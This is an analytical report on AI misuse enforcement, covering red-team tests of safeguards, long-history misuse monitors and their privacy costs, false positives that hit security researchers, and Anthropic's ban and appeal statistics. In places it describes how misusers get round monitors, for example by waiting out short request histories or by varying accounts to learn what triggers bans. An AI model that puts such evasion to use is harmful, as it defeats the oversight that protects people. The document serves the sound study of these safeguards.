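To test the safeguards, the company pays a "red team" to get around them and records how long each harmful request takes. Banning the testers would leave them less time to test and make the results erratic, so the company instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods that the testers aren't allowed to use.

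The company uses the total in a model of risk. Suppose a novice needs 60 harmful answers and could use two a day, so the project would take 30 days without safeguards. If finding ways around the safeguards takes 20 days, and five bans add three days each, the project now takes 65 days. The company estimates how many people would persist that long and how many would succeed. In this model, a ban reduces risk even if everyone can return, because some people give up before they finish.

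The company is hypothetical, and Clymer and colleagues do not estimate how long a real ban delays anyone. The delay could be short where a new account costs a few cents. The estimate also depends on detection, because bans add no time to a project that the company never notices. The method suits projects that need many answers over weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

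### Privacy and missing histories

To link requests made far apart, a monitor needs a long record of what people have asked. Sun and colleagues accept that storing this record indefinitely would violate privacy principles. But if the record covers only a short period, a patient misuser can wait until the earlier requests are no longer in it. Google's 55-day record of Gemini prompts, for example, would miss part of a project that took three months.

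TwinGate reduces the problem by merging similar requests and discarding those that no recent request has matched. Its accuracy held up when it kept a quarter of the traffic but fell sharply when it kept a tenth. It also stores embeddings instead of text, though these still represent what somebody asked. One processor could hold about six million requests, or about an hour of traffic at the system's top speed of 1,700 requests a second. A company that wanted to remember months of traffic would need far more storage and would hold far more information about its users.

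The 2025 defence stores only the 30 worst-looking requests from each user. A thief or a government would probably learn more from that list than from a random sample of the same person's conversations. Grouping requests across accounts also means that reviewers may read one person's conversations because of what somebody else asked. Grouping makes penalties harder to explain too. The Oversight Board wants companies to give users reasons for a penalty, but part of the evidence may be other people's private conversations.

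An AI company that has agreed not to store a business customer's requests can still judge each request as it arrives, but it can't compare it with earlier ones. If the agreement allows, the company could keep only a running score for each user. In the example above, it would then know that the total had reached 1.70, but a reviewer would have no requests to read and the user would have nothing specific to contest. I think such a score could justify closer checks on new requests, but not a strike. The customer may have its own logs, in which case it could do the monitoring if it had a good enough reason to.

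### Legitimate work that looks the same

A security researcher may ask for the same pieces of software as a thief, and a biologist may ask the same questions as somebody planning harm. A monitor can block these legitimate users often and still have a low false-positive rate across all users. In one of the August tests, the policy with perfect knowledge blocked 25 percent of the legitimate requests that matched a harmful project, but only 1.3 percent of all legitimate requests. A company that published only the second figure would seem to make few mistakes, even if it blocked a quarter of the requests from people in one field.

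People who use a service heavily are also more exposed to false alerts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that long sessions create more opportunities for them. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on detecting people who copy a model, simulated heavy legitimate users, including students who ask for one definition after another before an exam. None of the simulated users triggered the monitor, which acted at a suspicion score of 0.6, but 5 percent of the students' scores reached 0.57 or more.

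Approved access helps researchers whose employers can vouch for them, but it leaves out many of the independent scientists who complained to OpenAI. The company could ask users without approved access what their work is for before it issues a strike. A misuser can lie, but an honest researcher can usually point to a course, a client or a published project. The company would lose little by asking, because it can withhold the next answer until the user replies.

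## What Anthropic's ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. On its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. Readers can get a good idea of the scale of enforcement from these figures, but they can learn very little about how many bans were mistakes.

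| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

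The percentages are calculated as if all the appeals and reversals in a half-year concerned bans from that same half-year, but Anthropic probably decided some of the spring's appeals in the summer. When bans are rising quickly, this delay makes the success rate look lower than it is.

### Why neither percentage is an error rate

An anonymous banned subscriber argues on the website The Anthropic Verdict that 99.88 percent of the accounts banned in late 2025 "were not restored". The arithmetic is right, and the writer concedes that not every ban is wrongful. But the figure does not show how many bans were wrongful, and it would not support a claim by Anthropic that 99.88 percent of them were correct either.

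Most banned users never appeal. Someone who loses a free account may find it easier to open another or switch to a competitor, and an operator with thousands of false accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. A subscriber with months of work in Claude has much more reason to appeal. One person may also appeal several times. A failed appeal doesn't prove the ban was right, since the reviewer may have repeated the original mistake.

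If every reversal corrects a mistake, the number of wrongful bans is

reversals ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed).

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of wrongly banned users appeal or what share of their appeals succeed, so the published figures fit very different totals equally well. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed in early 2026 and half of their appeals succeeded, there were 168,000 wrongful bans, or 1.5 percent of all bans. If only a tenth appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, there were 840,000, or 7.4 percent.

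The totals also combine very different violations. Anthropic's help page lists repeated misuse, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service as reasons for a ban. A student banned for asking for algebra help from an unsupported country therefore counts the same as a banned scammer. Without separate totals, readers can't tell how much misuse Anthropic stopped.

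### Possible reasons for the eightfold rise

Anthropic doesn't explain the rise on its Transparency Hub. The company's growth may be one reason. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Bans rose about 17-fold over the same period. But revenue is a poor guide to the number of users, because a large business can spend millions of dollars through one account. Bans also fell by more than a third between late 2024 and early 2025.

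A change in what Anthropic counts is a less likely explanation for the eightfold rise, because Anthropic described the bans in the same way before and after it. The description had changed earlier. For late 2024 and the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. If Anthropic began counting more kinds of ban at that point, this could help explain why the total doubled from 690,000 to 1.45 million.

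False accounts could explain much of the increase in bans. Anthropic says one reseller in the distillation campaigns ran more than 20,000 of them at once. If Anthropic banned a network of that size every week, it would record 520,000 bans in six months, and about 19 such networks would account for the entire increase. However, users appealed nearly the same share of bans in both periods, 3.6 percent in late 2025 and 3.5 percent in early 2026. If nearly all of the extra bans had fallen on operators who never appeal, that share should have dropped sharply. So many of the extra accounts probably belonged to people who wanted them back. Those people weren't necessarily innocent, since a customer in an unsupported country who bought an account from a reseller would also want it back.

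Identity checks may have contributed in the later months. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison of two versions of an Anthropic help page, shows that the company was introducing the checks for "a few use cases" by spring. In August and September, Anthropic expanded its systems for detecting violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That was too late to affect this total, but the next one could be higher still.

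In *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 discussed possible causes and drew attention to Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, about three times as many as in the previous half-year. Even if every report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up only 0.13 percent of the total.

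Reversals rose about 25-fold, much faster than bans or appeals, but this increase is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to admit them, or corrected one large error that affected thousands of accounts. Either of the first two would raise the success rate of appeals, but the first would be bad for users and the second good.

### Claude's filters, warnings and appeals

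Someone who asks Claude for help with something harmful will often be stopped by a filter before facing any penalty. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers made from specially trained or instructed versions of Claude. Several can run at once during a conversation, each detecting one kind of violation. When a classifier flags a request, a safety filter may block the answer.

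The enhanced filters that Anthropic may apply to repeat violators end after "a period of no or few violations". This penalty seems well designed because users can keep working and can get the filters removed by following the rules. But more sensitive classifiers also flag more legitimate requests. If the stricter setting raised the rate of false flags from one in 1,000 requests to three in 1,000, a legitimate user who sends 1,000 requests a month would get about three false flags a month instead of one. If these count as violations, someone who got the stricter setting by mistake could have trouble leaving it.

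Users who receive a warning can dispute it by email. Anthropic says it first warns people who try to get Claude to reproduce copyrighted text, then suspends or terminates their accounts for repeat violations. In October 2026 the company adopted a policy against repeatedly abusing Claude itself, which *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) describes as aimed at people who bully the chatbot.

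To appeal a ban, a user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity can request a review even if their own accounts are in good standing. Anthropic tells users that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and more email. It mentions warnings only in connection with misuse, so a person banned over their location may not receive one.

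A banned Claude user can get the account back on appeal, unlike someone whose safety identifier OpenAI has blocked. Microsoft usually lets business customers respond before it suspends them, which is better than an appeal afterwards because their work isn't interrupted.

### When most of the flagged users are innocent

An accurate detector can still flag more legitimate users than misusers. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million users, of whom 0.1 percent, or 100,000, are misusers. If its detector catches 90 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it flags 90,000 misusers and 99,900 legitimate users.

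| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Legitimate users | 99,900,000 | 99,900 |

If the service bans everyone the detector flags, 53 percent of the users it bans will be legitimate, because legitimate users outnumber misusers 999 to 1.

The service's appeal figures might still look reassuring. If 5 percent of the wrongly banned users appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, while 3 percent of the misusers appealed and none succeeded, the service would receive about 7,700 appeals and reverse about 2,500 bans. Those reversals would be only 1.3 percent of its bans, even though more than half of the bans were mistakes.

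These numbers don't describe Claude, whose error rates and share of misusers aren't public. Anthropic also says it bans people for repeated violations, which should remove many of the errors in this example.

### Why strikes don't protect a security researcher

Requiring several strikes works very well against random errors. Suppose the service checks each user's activity three times, a month apart, and bans only users flagged every time. If the detector's errors are independent, a legitimate user's chance of being flagged three times is 0.1 percent cubed, or one in a billion. The service would probably ban none of the 99.9 million legitimate users. It would still ban 72,900 of the misusers, provided they kept misusing the service and the detector caught them independently each time.

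But many errors recur for the same users. A security researcher who analyses malware for a living will send similar requests next month, and the detector will probably wrongly flag them again. Suppose 11,100 of the legitimate users do work that looks like misuse, and the detector flags each of them 90 percent of the time and the remaining legitimate users 0.09 percent of the time. The total number of false flags in the first check is still 99,900.

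| Flags needed for a ban, in as many checks | Misusers banned | Legitimate users banned through random errors | Legitimate users banned because their work looks like misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 89,910 | 9,990 |
| 2 | 81,000 | 81 | 8,991 |
| 3 | 72,900 | probably none | 8,092 |

With three strikes, the service bans fewer than one in 10,000 legitimate users overall, but 73 percent of those whose work looks like misuse. If it checked everyone ten times and banned users at the third flag, it would ban nearly all the misusers and nearly all the legitimate users whose work looks like misuse, but only about nine other legitimate users.

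Strikes from a single conversation are even weaker evidence. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was repeatedly blocking security researchers' requests. If the filter flagged something earlier in a conversation, it could also block a harmless follow-up, so the researcher had to start again. One mistake by the filter could therefore produce several flags, and a company that counted each as a separate strike could ban someone because of that mistake.

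Correcting repeated errors requires better information about the user than another flag from the same detector can provide. Anthropic gives users a way to provide it through its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the filters for approved security professionals. The basic level is open to individual subscribers, while the higher levels are for organisations and developers. Anthropic warns that filters may still block work it has approved. The user can then report the block through a special form, according to an email from Anthropic that Fintable (2026) posted in September. In the email, Anthropic promises that staff will examine the specific block, but it also rules out some work, such as developing ransomware, whatever the user's status.

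Approved access helps only in fields where the company offers it. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* acknowledges that filters for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons can also catch ordinary work. If a researcher doesn't have approved access, a human reviewer who understands the field would have to check the flagged requests before the last strike. An appeal decided by another copy of the same classifier would probably fail for the same reason the researcher was banned.

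### Complaints about missing reasons

Users' most common complaint in 新智元's article is that Anthropic doesn't tell them what they did wrong. One developer wrote that Anthropic disabled a paid account on 3 October without warning and rejected the appeal with a general reference to its usage policy. When the developer appealed again, Anthropic replied that the decision was final. Another developer said their team lost two weeks of work and received a standard rejection, despite sending business documents. Others said Anthropic didn't answer their appeals, and one person appealed three times without learning the reason.

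The published figures don't show who appealed or how many appeals deserved to succeed. They therefore don't support 新智元's conclusion that the appeal process is practically useless, or its assumption that most people who appealed were heavy users who rely on Claude for work. The individual stories are also one-sided, and Anthropic may have had good grounds that the users left out. But if these accounts are accurate, the rejections fall well short of the Oversight Board's standard for giving reasons.

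Anthropic reportedly banned one user's new account after 15 minutes, before the user had sent a message, so the ban can't have been based on anything they asked Claude. The user's location or a link to other accounts is a more likely reason.

No AI Lockout, a campaign against unexplained account closures, wants every appeal to bring "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". It also says platforms sometimes reconsider a case after a public post attracts attention, which favours people with large followings. Personal contacts helped in a similar way in the Instagram case, where the threatened journalist got action through employees she knew.

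### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best available comparison of AI companies' disclosures. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, including whether each explains how it enforces its usage policy and whether it publishes enforcement statistics. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic was in a middle group that averaged 36, along with OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

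The only two questions on which OpenAI got credit and Anthropic didn't were about rewards for people who find flaws and how long the company keeps data, so OpenAI did no better on enforcement statistics at the time. The index has become less useful for judging due process. Earlier editions had questions about appeals and the reasons companies give users, but Wan and colleagues replaced these with questions about enforcement statistics and regional differences. A company can therefore get full marks for enforcement without telling users why it banned them.

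Anthropic has also published a report required by the EU's Digital Services Act, covering its moderation, penalties and complaint handling from May to December 2025. The report covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, so readers can't use it to explain the worldwide totals.

Even if every AI company published its number of bans, comparing them could be misleading. No AI Lockout, which lists official figures from several platforms in *Public Data. Public Sources*, warns that they aren't always comparable. Suppose an operator tries to open 10,000 false accounts with each of two companies. The first refuses them at sign-up and records no bans, while the second lets them in, bans them an hour later and records 10,000. The second company looks stricter, although the first stopped the operator sooner.

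The public would learn more from an audit than from another total. A company could have independent reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen bans, whether or not the users appealed. If they judged 20 to be wrong, the error rate would be about 2 percent, give or take roughly one percentage point. Auditing misuse, location and false-account bans separately would show where the mistakes were. The reviewers might miss some of the same mistakes the company does, so at least a few should know fields such as security and biology, where legitimate work is most likely to look like misuse.

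### The case for withholding details

A company has good reasons not to tell a banned user everything. If it reveals that a shared payment card linked the accounts, the operator will use different cards next time. If it quotes the request that triggered a classifier, a misuser can reword it. The company also has to assume that people will share what they learn. 新智元 mentions a public guide that collects advice on avoiding Claude bans. Honest users presumably wrote some of that advice for each other, but resellers can read it too.

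Keeping the reasons for bans secret works least well against the largest operators. Someone with 20,000 accounts can vary one feature at a time, such as the payment card or location, and see which accounts avoid a ban, so withholding all reasons may slow them only a little. An honest user with one account can't run that test, and without an explanation has nothing to answer in an appeal.

The company can reduce this problem by naming the rule but not the method of detection. "We believe you opened this account from an unsupported country" gives an honest user something to disprove without revealing whether the evidence was an address, a card or a phone number. For suspected misuse, the notice could name the general subject, such as malware. In a few cases, such as an active police investigation, even naming the subject may reveal too much.

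None of this justifies withholding aggregate figures. An operator would learn almost nothing useful from the number of bans for each type of violation, or from the error rate in a random audit. A very detailed breakdown might show which kinds of misuse a company rarely catches, but broad categories would avoid that.
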